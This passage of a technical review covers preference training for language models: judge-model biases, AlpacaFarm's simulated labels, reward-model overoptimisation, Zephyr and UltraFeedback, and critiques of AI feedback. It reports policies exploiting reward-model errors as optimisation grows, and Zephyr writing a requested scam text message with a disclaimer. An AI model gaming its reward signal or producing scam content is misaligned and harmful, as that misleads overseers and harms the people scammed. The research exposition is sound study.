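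Closely matched answers are harder to judge. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, asked four judge models released in 2024 and 2025 to choose between summaries of nearly equal length. Swapping the order reversed between 24% and 53% of the verdicts, and the judges usually favoured the summary next to the article in the prompt. Zarei and colleagues think judges rely on position when they see little difference in quality. Letting judges answer "equal" and having them assess each criterion first reduced the disagreement between orders by 44% to 65%. Lee and colleagues' prompt forced a choice, although the averaged probabilities could still express a tie.

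The same judge's position bias can also vary by task. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 showed only a small position bias on MT-Bench. But *BayesJudge* (2026) reports a strong bias when the model compared summaries. Of 908 verdicts that depended on the order, 794 favoured the second summary.

Swapping the order of the responses and averaging the judge's results is therefore still worthwhile. It is essential for typed decision models, a new and cheaper kind of judge that returns probabilities without writing text. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight of these models, and all were biased by position. Averaging removes this bias by construction when the judge gives probabilities. However, *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that a position-swap strategy lowered the accuracy of three judges by 6.5 to 11.1 points on adversarial test data.

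Researchers can control for length in the answers themselves or, as in the Google study, in the analysis afterwards. Zarei and colleagues found that the longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons when lengths were unrestricted, and 57% after the models rewrote their summaries to a fixed length. Some of the original advantage may have been justified, since a longer summary can hold more information. Norman and colleagues, who studied conversation rather than summaries, found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their 21 judges.

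Some judges now penalize length instead of rewarding it. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better of two answers with superfluous text, all five judges from 2026 turned against it too often, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewarded padding. A fixed correction for favoring long answers would make such a judge worse. The 2026 judges still reacted to other stylistic features, such as an emotional tone or an invented citation, as strongly as the older ones did.

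A judge's preference for its own answers is the hardest of these biases to measure, because a good model's answers may really be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own answers with independent reference judgements. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) also controls for the judge's uncertainty. It takes questions on which the judge's own answer was worse, and replaces that answer with an equally poor one from another model. If the judge favours the substitute just as much, its original choice reflected uncertainty rather than self-preference. On average, this uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference measured in earlier experiments.

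Some judges remained biased towards their own answers after the control. Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, favoured its own inferior answers with an average probability of 43.5% on one set of everyday instructions, and 22.9 percentage points of that remained. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that detailed marking criteria do not remove the bias either, and that it was strongest where the judge recognised an answer as its own. The usual precaution is to use a judge from a different model family.

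Self-preference can't explain Lee and colleagues' main result, because PaLM 2 labelled answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's data, and people judged the final policies. Direct RLAIF is more vulnerable to self-preference because the labeller graded answers from a copy of itself and could reinforce any existing bias toward its own style.

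## AlpacaFarm, a pipeline run with both human and simulated labels

Google's study found no significant difference between human and model preference labels for summaries and helpful dialogue, but an earlier experiment with general instructions, *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), did find one. It ran InstructGPT's three stages on one base model, using preference labels from crowdworkers in some runs and from language models in others. People then judged the resulting policies.

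AlpacaFarm mainly aimed to build a simulator in which researchers could develop training methods cheaply before paying for human labels, so it deliberately made some of the simulated labels wrong.

### One starting point and two sources of labels

Dubois and colleagues started from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and used data from Alpaca, whose instructions and answers were written by text-davinci-003. They used 10,000 of these demonstrations for SFT, another 10,000 instructions for preference labels and 20,000 for PPO. The SFT model wrote two answers to each instruction in the preference set, and both crowdworkers and simulated annotators labelled the pairs. The researchers trained a separate reward model on each set of labels, then used PPO to train a policy against each reward model.

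The prompts and demonstrations were therefore synthetic in every run, including those with human labels. The experiment measures the quality gap only at the preference stage, for a model already trained on a teacher's answers. It can't show what human demonstrations would have added.

The crowdworkers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Of 34 candidates, the researchers kept 16 who agreed with them more than 70% of the time on a 25-question test. Labelling the 10,000 pairs cost $3,000. The researchers later dismissed one worker whose choices matched GPT-4's only about half the time and discarded their labels. GPT-4 therefore had a small influence even on the human data.

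### Thirteen simulated annotators and a quarter of the labels flipped

A single model with a fixed prompt gives much more consistent labels than a group of people. To imitate a group, Dubois and colleagues wrote prompts for 13 simulated annotators, five using GPT-4, four using ChatGPT and four using text-davinci-003. The prompts differed in format and worked examples. One GPT-4 annotator had instructions to prefer long answers, and another to prefer short ones. They randomized the order of the two answers because the models tended to choose the first.

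People are also inconsistent from one pair to the next, so the researchers flipped 25% of the simulated labels. They chose labels at random for half of the pairs, and half of those labels went to the answer that the simulated annotator would have rejected. This also saved money, since a model had to judge only half the pairs. A thousand such labels cost $6, compared with $300 for human ones.

If the simulated annotators would choose answer A with probability $p$, the chance that the final label favours A is

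$$p' = 0.25 + 0.5\,p$$

For $p = 0.9$ this gives 0.7. A is still more likely to be chosen, so with unlimited data a reward model would learn to rank the answers in the same order. But the score difference that fits these labels falls from $\log(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$ to $\log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$, and with only 10,000 pairs the random errors do not average out completely.

For comparison, AlpacaFarm also trained on labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, with no labels flipped. GPT-4 was already aligned and far stronger than the policy, so this training amounts to distilling GPT-4's judgements.

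### Agreement and variance

Dubois and colleagues measured two properties of each source of labels. Agreement is how often a label matches the majority vote of three people. Variance is how often a label differs from the majority of three other labels from the same source, so labels chosen by coin toss would score 0.5.

| Source of labels | Agreement with human majority, % | Variance |
|---|---|---|
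| A person outside the majority vote | 66 | 0.35 |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 65 | 0.10 |
| 13 simulated annotators | 65 | 0.26 |
| The same 13 with 25% flipped | 57.5 (expected) | 0.43 |

The expected agreement in the last row follows from the flips: $0.75 \times 65 + 0.25 \times 35 = 57.5$.

GPT-4 matched the human majority about as often as a single person did. But GPT-4 nearly always made the same choice when it labeled a pair again, so its errors were mostly systematic, which fits Lambert's rule of thumb about synthetic preference data. The majority of four GPT-4 labels differed from the majority of four human labels on about a third of the pairs. Some of that difference must be noise in the human votes, but some is bias, which more GPT-4 labels would not remove.

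AlpacaFarm's human annotators agreed with each other less often than InstructGPT's contractors, who agreed 72.6% of the time. This may be partly because both answers in each pair came from the same small model, and some pairs differed only in punctuation. The annotators marked about 18% of their choices as slight preferences, which the researchers treated the same as the rest.

The flips also made the simulated labels more erratic than the human ones. Dubois and colleagues had picked the lowest flip rate they tested that led to overoptimisation, which also occurred with human labels.

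### What people preferred

Crowdworkers compared each model's answers to 805 instructions with answers from the teacher, text-davinci-003.

| Model | Preference labels | Win rate, % |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA without fine-tuning | None | 7 |
| SFT model | None | 44 |
| PPO | Crowdworkers | 55 |
| PPO | One GPT-4 prompt | 50 |
| PPO | 13 simulated annotators, 25% flipped | 43 |

Most of the improvement came from the synthetic demonstrations, which raised the win rate by 37 points. Human preference labels added another 11 points, making the policy better than its teacher. Using GPT-4's labels instead added 6 points, or about 55% of the gain from human labels, and using the noisy simulated labels added nothing.

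These win rates have wide margins of error. With 805 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/805} \approx 1.8$ percentage points. The difference between two independent win rates has a standard error of about 2.5 points and a 95% margin of error of about 4.9. The five-point advantage of human over GPT-4 labels could therefore be anywhere from almost 0 to 10 points, and GPT-4's 6-point gain over the SFT model could be anywhere from 1 to 11. The one-point loss from the noisy labels could easily be due to chance.

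The 55% share is even less certain because it is a ratio of two uncertain gains. The same assumptions give a range from about 13% to 98%. It is fairly safe to conclude that GPT-4's labels helped and that human labels probably helped more, but these results don't show that model labels generally deliver half the benefit.

All the models answered the same instructions, which may make the comparisons somewhat more precise than this calculation assumes. But the margins don't account for differences between training runs or the choice of when to stop training. The human labels may also have had an advantage because the final judges came from the same pool of crowdworkers (a later section covers judges that also supply training labels).

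A later test did not reproduce the advantage of human labels. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used DPO to train Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter assistant built on Llama 2, on AlpacaFarm's released labels. The model's average over 11 benchmarks was 56.8 before this training, 56.2 after training on the human labels and 56.9 after training on GPT-4's. The corresponding scores for instruction following alone were 44.2, 44.5 and 46.3. This is weak evidence about which labels are better, because the GPT-4 set had about twice as many pairs (19,465 versus 9,686) and neither set changed the overall average by more than 0.6 points.

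### Overoptimisation with human labels and with noisy ones

Dubois and colleagues ran PPO on human labels for up to 390 steps. The win rate peaked after 40 to 80 steps and then fell while the reward model's scores kept rising, a pattern called overoptimisation.

The same pattern appeared with best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the SFT model unchanged. The model writes $n$ answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. A larger $n$ gives the search more chances to find an answer that the reward model overrates. The best value of $n$ was about 16.

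The noisy simulated labels reproduced this rise and fall, but the clean GPT-4 labels did not. With GPT-4 as both labeller and judge, win rates kept rising as optimisation became stronger, and best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO. With human labels and human judges, PPO was the best method. A researcher who relied on the GPT-4 simulation would have chosen the wrong method and trained for too long.

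Further tests identified the flips as the main cause. Without flips, the 13 annotators produced no decline in best-of-$n$ sampling, while a single GPT-4 prompt with flips apparently produced one. Overoptimisation was strongest with both the flips and the full set of annotators.

The lack of a decline does not prove that people would have kept preferring the GPT-4-trained policy. The policy may have kept getting better at satisfying GPT-4 while people began to like its answers less. The human win rate of 50% was measured at only one point, 30 steps into training, so it can't rule this out.

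### Why errors in a reward model attract the policy

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a simple model of the problem. Suppose that a reward-model score $s$ is the sum of an answer's true quality $q$ and an independent error $e$, all measured from their averages and normally distributed. Then the expected quality of an answer with score $s$ is

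$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(q)}{\operatorname{Var}(q)+\operatorname{Var}(e)}\; s$$

If quality and error vary equally, an answer that scores 2 points above average is expected to be only 1 point better than average, with the other point due to error. Noisier labels make the errors larger, so less of each increase in score reflects better quality.

But in this model, true quality never falls as the score rises. The actual decline must have another cause, such as errors that grow as answers become less like those in the training data.

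Noise isn't necessary for a decline either. Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for people and had it label answer pairs with perfect consistency. They trained smaller reward models on those labels and optimised policies against them. The large model's scores for the policies first rose and then fell. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the gain followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d^2 = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

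where $d^2$ is the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. If the gain peaked at $n = 16$, this formula would leave only about 36% of it at $n = 1{,}024$. More training data and larger reward models reduced the decline. The clean labels in AlpacaFarm may therefore have moved the peak beyond the range tested rather than removed it.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested clean and noisy labels with AlpacaFarm's materials. AlpacaFarm's human-preference reward model supplied the labels in place of people, and in one condition the researchers flipped 25% of them. They trained five small reward models on the same labels with different random seeds and scored each answer by the lowest of the five scores, so an answer gained nothing if only one model overrated it. In best-of-$n$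 sampling, this stopped the decline in quality and improved final quality over a single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and up to 75% with noisy ones. The problem evidently occurred even with clean labels, and noise made it worse.

PPO with five reward models still needed a small KL penalty of 0.01. With one reward model, preventing overoptimisation required a penalty of 0.2, which lowered quality considerably. Using five reward models cannot correct a bias in the labels, because all five learn it.

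*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports that retraining the reward model over successive rounds also reduced overoptimisation in simulations. The benefit began to level off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained.

### Why the most faithful simulator trained the worst model

The noisy simulated labels best imitated a human-labelled project, because training methods succeeded and failed with them much as they did with human labels. Yet people liked the resulting policy no better than the SFT model. Dubois and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between faithfulness and performance. Random errors help a simulator reproduce overoptimisation, but they contain no information about which answer is better. For training a model that people will use, the researchers recommend a single consistent annotator. They warn in their summary of the project that even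 then, the transfer from simulated labels to human judges "can be brittle".

Noise alone does not explain the results, since the human labels were much noisier than GPT-4's but trained the best policy. The human labels had no systematic bias relative to the judges, who were the same kind of people. Their errors were also probably less harmful. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that disagreement in preference data is concentrated on complex or ambiguous prompts. A wrong label does little damage when two answers are almost equally good. AlpacaFarm's coin tosses, by contrast, replaced labels for obvious and difficult pairs alike.

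Reward models can still learn a good deal from such data. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained a Llama 3.1-8B reward model with half of the labels random, much as in AlpacaFarm. The model's average accuracy on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with a known better answer, fell from 84.3% to 75.7%. With entirely random labels, it was 53.2%, close to chance.

The number of labels may also have mattered. Google's smallest, error-prone labeller had trained a good policy from tens of thousands of pairs, and AlpacaFarm had 10,000. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the attainable improvement depends on the number of comparisons $M$ and the permitted KL divergence $K$ from the starting policy. Their result is roughly

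$$\text{gain} \propto \sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

With few comparisons, letting the policy move further from its starting point brings no more improvement and risks overoptimisation. Adding comparisons helps, but slowly. If the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, going from 10,000 to 100,000 raises it by about 12%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law on up to 300,000 comparisons, labeled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model instead of people. The trend held when 33.6% of the labels differed from the clean ones, although the fit was slightly looser. They suspect that noisy data need more comparisons before the trend becomes clear. Their noise flipped labels more often on close pairs than on obvious ones, so it was milder than AlpacaFarm's. They tested only ways of selecting or reweighting existing answers and did not train a policy.

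### A correlation of 0.98 between rankings

Dubois and colleagues judged the simulator mainly by whether it ranked training methods correctly. They compared the ranking of methods trained on noisy simulated labels and evaluated by simulated judges with the ranking of methods trained on human labels and evaluated by human judges. The Spearman correlation between the two was 0.98, where 1 means identical order.

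The results list ten systems with both kinds of win rate. Their order differs in only two places, in each of which two neighbours swap ranks. If $\delta_i$ is the difference between a system's two ranks and there are $N$ systems, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i \delta_i^2}{N(N^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{10 \times 99} \approx 0.98$$

Four of the ten systems were models the researchers had not trained, from plain LLaMA to GPT-4. These differ so much in quality that almost any judge would rank most of them correctly. Among the other six systems, the correlation was 0.94, with one pair swapped in rank.

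| Rank mismatch | Simulated win rates, % | Human win rates, % |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on 10,000 demonstrations against SFT on 52,000 | 36.7 and 39.2 | 44.3 and 40.7 |
| PPO against ChatGPT | 46.8 and 61.4 | 55.1 and 52.9 |

The researchers do not consider either mismatch serious. The human ratings suggested that the larger SFT dataset made the model much worse, but the researchers did not expect that, nor did they expect a 7-billion-parameter model to be much better than ChatGPT. The instruction to keep answers under 1,000 characters counted against ChatGPT, because both human and simulated judges liked longer ones. The simulated judges may also have favoured ChatGPT, because four of the 13 used that model and the researchers had noticed that simulated judges preferred answers from their own model.

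A correct ranking of methods is weak evidence of the quality of a particular policy. With simulated judges, PPO on the noisy labels raised the score from 36.7% to 46.8%, but human judges saw no gain in a policy trained on such labels. The best settings also did not fully transfer between human and simulated labels. The KL coefficient for PPO was 0.02 on human labels, the same as InstructGPT's, and 0.002 on simulated ones. Dubois and colleagues attribute this to the different scales of the reward-model scores.

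### Longer answers

Preference optimisation also made the answers about 2.3 times as long, raising the average from 278 characters for the SFT model to 637.7 after PPO on simulated labels. The main text of the AlpacaFarm paper mistakenly gives the PPO figure as 637 tokens, but the appendix lists it in characters, and the researchers had limited answers to 300 tokens.

The increase occurred with both kinds of labels, as these average lengths in characters show:

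| Model | Human labels | Simulated labels |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model, for comparison | 278 | 278 |
| Best of 4 | 479 | 483 |
| Best of 16 | 565 | 571 |
| Best of 128 | 680 | 705 |
| PPO, 20 steps | – | 638 |
| PPO, 40 steps | 683 | – |
| PPO, 80 steps | 624 | 863 |
| PPO, 200 steps | 496 | – |

The labels encouraged this, since people chose the longer answer 62% of the time and the simulated annotators 64%. People also favoured answers containing lists 69% of the time, and the simulated annotators 63%. When asked for the five most common causes of stress, the SFT model named five in one sentence, while the PPO model gave a numbered list with an explanation of each.

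Plain LLaMA wrote the longest answers, at 951 characters, but won only 7% of the time, so length alone was not enough to win. Overoptimisation was not simply padding either, because with human labels, answers became shorter again between 40 and 200 steps while the win rate declined.

Dubois and colleagues did not adjust the win rates for length, and they say they do not know how much of the improvement came from style rather than accuracy. Some of the added detail was wrong. When the prompt asked who made Berlin, the SFT model's answer was that the German people had. The policy trained on human labels generated a paragraph of history that misidentified Otto von Bismarck as the city's mayor, and the one trained on simulated labels generated the claim that the Romans had conquered Berlin and renamed it "Berlinium".

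Correcting for length does not necessarily prevent overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that DPO and similar methods also overoptimise, although they train no separate reward model. Penalising length during training changed the win rate reached at a given KL divergence, but it did not prevent the decline in win rate and may have made it worse.

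## Zephyr and what AI preference labels add to good demonstrations

The best policy in AlpacaFarm owed part of its quality to crowdworkers' preference labels. Later in 2023, a team at Hugging Face trained an assistant called Zephyr without collecting any human preference labels. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) followed InstructGPT's order of stages, but GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the demonstrations, GPT-4 labeled the preferences, and DPO replaced the reward model and PPO. The team started from Mistral 7B, then the strongest open base model of its size.

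The labels came from *UltraFeedback*, a new public dataset that Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built for projects that could not afford human labels. Lambert calls it the first prominent synthetic preference dataset and credits it with starting the wave of models trained with DPO.

### How UltraFeedback makes a preference pair

UltraFeedback contains 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. Models wrote some of these prompts, but people wrote the about 20,000 that came from ShareGPT. Zephyr's preference stage therefore still used some human-written prompts, though no human answers or labels.

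For each prompt, Cui and colleagues picked four models at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from GPT-4 to Alpaca. The pool included several sizes of the same model family. Large and small Llama models write in a similar style, so that style appears in both good and bad answers, and a reward model can't easily use it as a shortcut for quality. They also gave each model a randomly chosen principle, such as honesty, to make the answers more varied.

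GPT-4 then read the prompt with all four answers and rated each answer from 1 to 5 on four aspects: instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Its instructions described what each rating meant and required it to give its reasons. Seeing the answers together helped it apply the same standard to all of them.

Tunstall and colleagues averaged each answer's ratings on the four aspects, then used the averages to form pairs. Suppose the averages for one prompt are 4.5, 4.0, 3.0 and 2.0 (invented numbers). The answer rated 4.5 becomes the preferred one, and the rejected one is picked at random from the other three. They picked at random instead of always taking the worst answer because they wanted more variety and a harder task for the policy. DPO does not use the size of the difference, so a pair rated 4.5 and 4.0 counts the same as one rated 4.5 and 2.0.

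Cui and colleagues did use the size when they trained a reward model on the data. They subtracted a margin $m$, the difference between GPT-4's ratings rescaled to between 0 and 1:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l) - m\big)$$

If the reward model scores the preferred answer 0.8 higher, the loss is about 0.37 without a margin and about 0.55 with $m = 0.5$. The margin therefore pushes the scores further apart when GPT-4 rated the preferred answer as much better.

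Three students compared 400 pairs to check GPT-4's judgement. They could declare a tie, so chance agreement was 33%, and the results are not comparable with those for InstructGPT's contractors. GPT-4 agreed with a single student 59.7% of the time, while the students agreed with each other 55% to 58% of the time. GPT-4 matched the students' majority choice in 68.6% of cases.

A reward model trained only on UltraFeedback predicted human choices in four other datasets with an average accuracy of 66.8%. Adding three datasets of human preferences to the training data raised the average to 71.0%, but three of the four test sets came from those same datasets. On the fourth, WebGPT, which was not in the training data, accuracy barely changed (65.1% before and 65.2% after). The human data apparently taught the model more about those particular datasets than about what people like in general.

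Cui and colleagues also used a reward model trained on the combined data to run PPO on a 13-billion-parameter assistant. Its average win rate on three benchmarks rose from 52.9% to 69.7%, according to GPT-4. On a sample of 266 comparisons, people put the PPO model's win rate at 64.3%, close to GPT-4's 67.3%. They disagreed more on some sets of prompts. On those from UltraChat, GPT-4 put the win rate at 61.0%, but people put it at only 46.3%. On another set, people rated the model higher than GPT-4 did.

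### Zephyr's training and results

Zephyr's demonstrations came from UltraChat, a collection of 1.47 million dialogues generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo. A first model trained on all of them made capitalisation mistakes and tended to begin answers with "I don't have personal experiences", even when someone asked how to clean a car. Tunstall and colleagues corrected the capitalisation and filtered out such answers, which left about 200,000 dialogues. They trained for one pass over the remaining dialogues and three passes over the preference pairs. Each run typically took two to four hours on 16 graphics processors.

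The main tests were MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades a model's answers from 1 to 10, and AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares the model's answers to 805 instructions with text-davinci-003's answers.

| Model | Parameters | Training after pretraining | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 7 billion | SFT and DPO, model labels | 7.34 | 90.6 |
| Xwin-LM | 7 billion | SFT and PPO, model labels | 6.19 | 87.8 |
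| Vicuna | 33 billion | SFT on a model's answers | 7.12 | 89.0 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 70 billion | RLHF | 6.86 | 92.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Undisclosed | RLHF | 7.94 | 89.4 |
| GPT-4 | Undisclosed | RLHF | 8.99 | 95.3 |

Zephyr became known for beating Llama 2 Chat, a model ten times its size that Meta had trained with a lot of human feedback, but it did so only on MT-Bench. The result shows that a small team could make a competitive assistant cheaply. It doesn't measure the quality gap between human and model labels, because the two assistants also had different base models, prompts and training methods.

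Tunstall and colleagues also left out or replaced single stages, which is more informative. The last row shows the finished model, and the other models had at most one pass of DPO.

| Training of Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate, % |
|---|---|---|
| DPO without SFT | 4.76 | 30.8 |
| SFT | 6.64 | 85.7 |
| SFT, then SFT on the preferred answers | 6.19 | 78.5 |
| SFT, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1 |
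| SFT, then three passes of DPO | 7.34 | 90.6 |

DPO was no substitute for SFT. The model trained without demonstrations had trouble learning the format of a conversation. In one sample it correctly answered a riddle about overtaking someone in a race, then kept printing the markers that separate the speakers' turns.

Adding one pass of DPO to the SFT model improved MT-Bench by 0.36 points. AlpacaEval rose by only 0.4 percentage points, well within the standard error of 1.2, although Tunstall and colleagues describe the gain as large on both benchmarks. AlpacaEval improved clearly only after further passes. By then the model had practically memorised which answer in each training pair was preferred. This would normally be a warning sign, but its benchmark scores kept rising. Longer DPO training lowered the scores only if the SFT stage had lasted more than one pass.

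DPO improved the model, but further SFT on the preferred answers from the same dataset made it worse. Training on pairs of better and worse answers evidently taught the model something that copying the better ones didn't.

Zephyr remained much weaker than the commercial models at maths and coding. It made an arithmetic error even in a published sample that Tunstall and colleagues picked to show its progress. In the sample, a startup spends $8,000 in its first year and half the previous year's amount in each following year. The SFT model put the two-year total at $16,000, and Zephyr correctly gave $12,000. But when asked about the third year, Zephyr listed $8,000, $4,000 and $2,000 and again gave a total of $12,000 instead of $14,000.

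They also made no attempt to train the model to be harmless. When asked for a scam text message, Zephyr wrote one and added a disclaimer that it was for educational purposes. GPT-4 both labelled the training pairs and graded the results. Tunstall and colleagues name this as their main limitation, since GPT-4 tends to favour long answers and models trained on its output. They report no human ratings of Zephyr alongside these scores.

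### A strong judge and a weaker teacher

Zephyr's recipe used a stronger model to judge answers than to write the demonstrations. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) suspected in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that this mismatch explained most of the preference stage's apparent benefit. A project with the budget to have GPT-4 compare answers could also use it to write the demonstrations.

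They took about 46,000 single prompts from ShareGPT and compared three ways of using them:

- SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts.
- SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then DPO on the other 90% with GPT-4 as judge.
- SFT on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts.

Ten percent was enough for the first stage, because more demonstrations had hardly improved a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Each DPO pair contained one answer from the teacher and one from the model being trained, which had worked better than using two answers from the model being trained. The base models came from the Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek families. GPT-4 both labelled the pairs and judged the final test, AlpacaEval, using the same prompt. Sharma and colleagues expected this to favour the models trained on GPT-4's preferences.

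GPT-4's preference labels raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points over SFT on GPT-3.5's answers for every base model except Llama 7B, which improved much less. But plain SFT on GPT-4's answers matched or beat the full pipeline with every base model. The result was the same when Claude replaced GPT-4 as teacher and judge.

Next, they had GPT-4 write the demonstrations in the full pipeline too. The first stage, SFT, then produced a much better model, and the preference stage added little or nothing to it.

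On Mistral 7B, PPO raised the win rate by at most 3.4 points, compared with 14.4 for DPO, and left the model about 20 points below a model trained with SFT on GPT-4's answers. Sharma and colleagues caution that their small computing budget may explain why PPO did worse than DPO.

### Is the preference stage unnecessary?

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. In recipes like Zephyr's, a weaker model writes the demonstrations and a stronger one judges the answers.
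2. Adding the stronger model's labels then improves the policy considerably.
3. SFT on the stronger model's own answers improves it at least as much.
4. Once the stronger model writes the demonstrations, its labels add almost nothing.
5. Therefore, most of the measured benefit of AI preference labels comes from bringing in a stronger model, which SFT can do more simply.

The experiments support this conclusion for the models of early 2024, though the test has some limitations. GPT-4 graded models trained on its own answers, so a bias toward its own style could have raised their win rates. The length of their answers may also have helped, as in the earlier comparison on Alpaca's prompts. AlpacaEval also doesn't measure harmlessness, and Sharma and colleagues still consider AI feedback a cheap and promising way to train for it.

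Concluding that the preference stage is unnecessary would go much further, and InstructGPT is a counterexample. Its contractors both wrote the demonstrations and ranked the answers, so the teachers were no weaker than the judges, yet the final model clearly beat the SFT model. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people often recognise a better answer than they would take the trouble to write. Writing a detailed, well-informed answer takes more work than choosing between two. For a language model, comparing two answers can take more work than writing one, because it has to read both first.

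The value of preference labels therefore depends on the gap between the demonstrations and the best answers the judge can recognise. This gap can be wide with human contractors, even when the same person writes the demonstrations and judges the answers, but it was apparently narrow when GPT-4 did both.

The comparisons must also include some good answers, so a wide gap alone is not enough. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation of 100 possible answers, ranked by quality. The teacher mostly gave answers around the 80th percentile and the student around the 40th. Training the student to imitate the teacher worked better than training it on 500,000 labelled pairs of its own answers.

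The factor of $\exp(r/\beta)$ in the formula behind DPO shows why. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer whose reward is 0.5 higher than a typical answer's becomes $e^5 \approx 148$ times as likely relative to it. If the student gave that answer once in a million attempts before, it would still give it only about once in 7,000. SFT on a teacher's answers doesn't tie the student to its earlier probabilities in this way.

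The simulation doesn't fully explain the real experiments, though, because the real pairs did include an answer from the teacher. In another test, Llama 7B reached a win rate of 45.0% when trained on pairs that included its own answers and 47.6% on pairs made for Mistral 7B. Mistral reached 71.1% on its own pairs and 68.5% on Llama's. Swapping the data changed each model's win rate by only 2.6 points, so much of the difference in their results from preference training must come from the base models.

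Zephyr's results only partly fit this account. GPT-4 was one of the 17 models in UltraFeedback's pool, so it wrote one of the four answers to almost a quarter of the prompts. DPO therefore exposed Zephyr to better answers than GPT-3.5 Turbo had written for the first stage. But if better answers were all that mattered, SFT on the preferred ones should also have helped, and instead it lowered both scores. The preferred answers came from many models, whereas Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 answer every prompt, which may be why SFT did so much better in their experiment.

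Developers have since found another way to use a strong model, which combines features of both stages. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answer and the teacher assesses every token in it. Lambert gives the usual signal for a token $a_t$ after the preceding text $s_t$:

$$A_t = \log\frac{\pi_T(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Here $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ is the student. If the teacher gives the token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.2, the signal is $\log 3 \approx 1.1$, and training makes the token more likely. The student learns from its own mistakes, as in preference optimisation, but each answer gives it far more information than a single verdict would. Models trained with such methods include Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

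### Choosing which answers to compare

Newer experiments suggest that preference labels can still improve a well-trained SFT model considerably if the pairs are chosen well. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) started from the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, an open assistant based on Llama 3.1. The researchers had 30 open models answer UltraFeedback's prompts and tested different rules for picking two answers to compare. A large language model rated the two answers on UltraFeedback's four aspects, and the researchers used DPO to train the SFT model on the resulting preferences.

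Their own rules use a reward model, updated as the labels come in, that gives every answer an estimated score and a margin of uncertainty. One rule, DeltaUCB, picks the two answers that could plausibly differ the most. Suppose the estimates are 3.0 ± 0.2 for answer A, 2.6 ± 0.9 for B and 1.0 ± 0.3 for C (again invented). A could beat C by up to $3.2 - 0.7 = 2.5$, and B could beat C by up to $3.5 - 0.7 = 2.8$. The rule picks B and C, and the label also shows whether B is as good as it might be. The other rule, DRTS, draws random scores from the range of plausible values, then picks the highest-scoring answer from one draw and the lowest-scoring answer from another.

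The table shows gains in percentage points. The first column of gains is for the policy's average score on four tests (maths, following precise instructions, truthfulness and AlpacaEval 2), which started at 50.6. The last column is for a separate reward model trained on the same pairs and tested on RewardBench 2, where it started at 29.0.

| Rule for choosing the pair | Answers judged per prompt | Policy | Reward model |
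|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback's original pairs | 4 | +3.7 | +29.5 |
| Two random answers | 2 | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| Two answers that are probably strong | 2 | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| The best and the worst of 30 | 30 | +11.1 | +31.8 |
| DRTS | 2 | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | +12.0 | +33.9 |
| A large Qwen 3 model's answer over a small one's | 0 | +13.7 | +10.0 |

The original pairs, which are close to what Zephyr used, added only 3.7 points to this newer model. DRTS added more than three times as much. Much of the difference came from AlpacaEval 2, which a model judges, but DRTS's average gain on the other three tests was still twice as large (8.3 points compared with 4.0). The policy did better with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by either new rule than with 60,000 random pairs. The reward model needed more data, about 40,000 pairs, to do as well as it did with the full original dataset.

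Pairing two strong answers was worse than choosing at random. Melikidze and colleagues explain that such pairs are ambiguous and the policy learns little from them, whereas pairing a strong answer with a clearly weaker one gives a less noisy signal. This result goes against Zephyr's design, which made the task harder by not always using the worst answer as the rejected one. It also counts against the idea that DPO only distils better answers, since the pairs of strong answers contained plenty of them.

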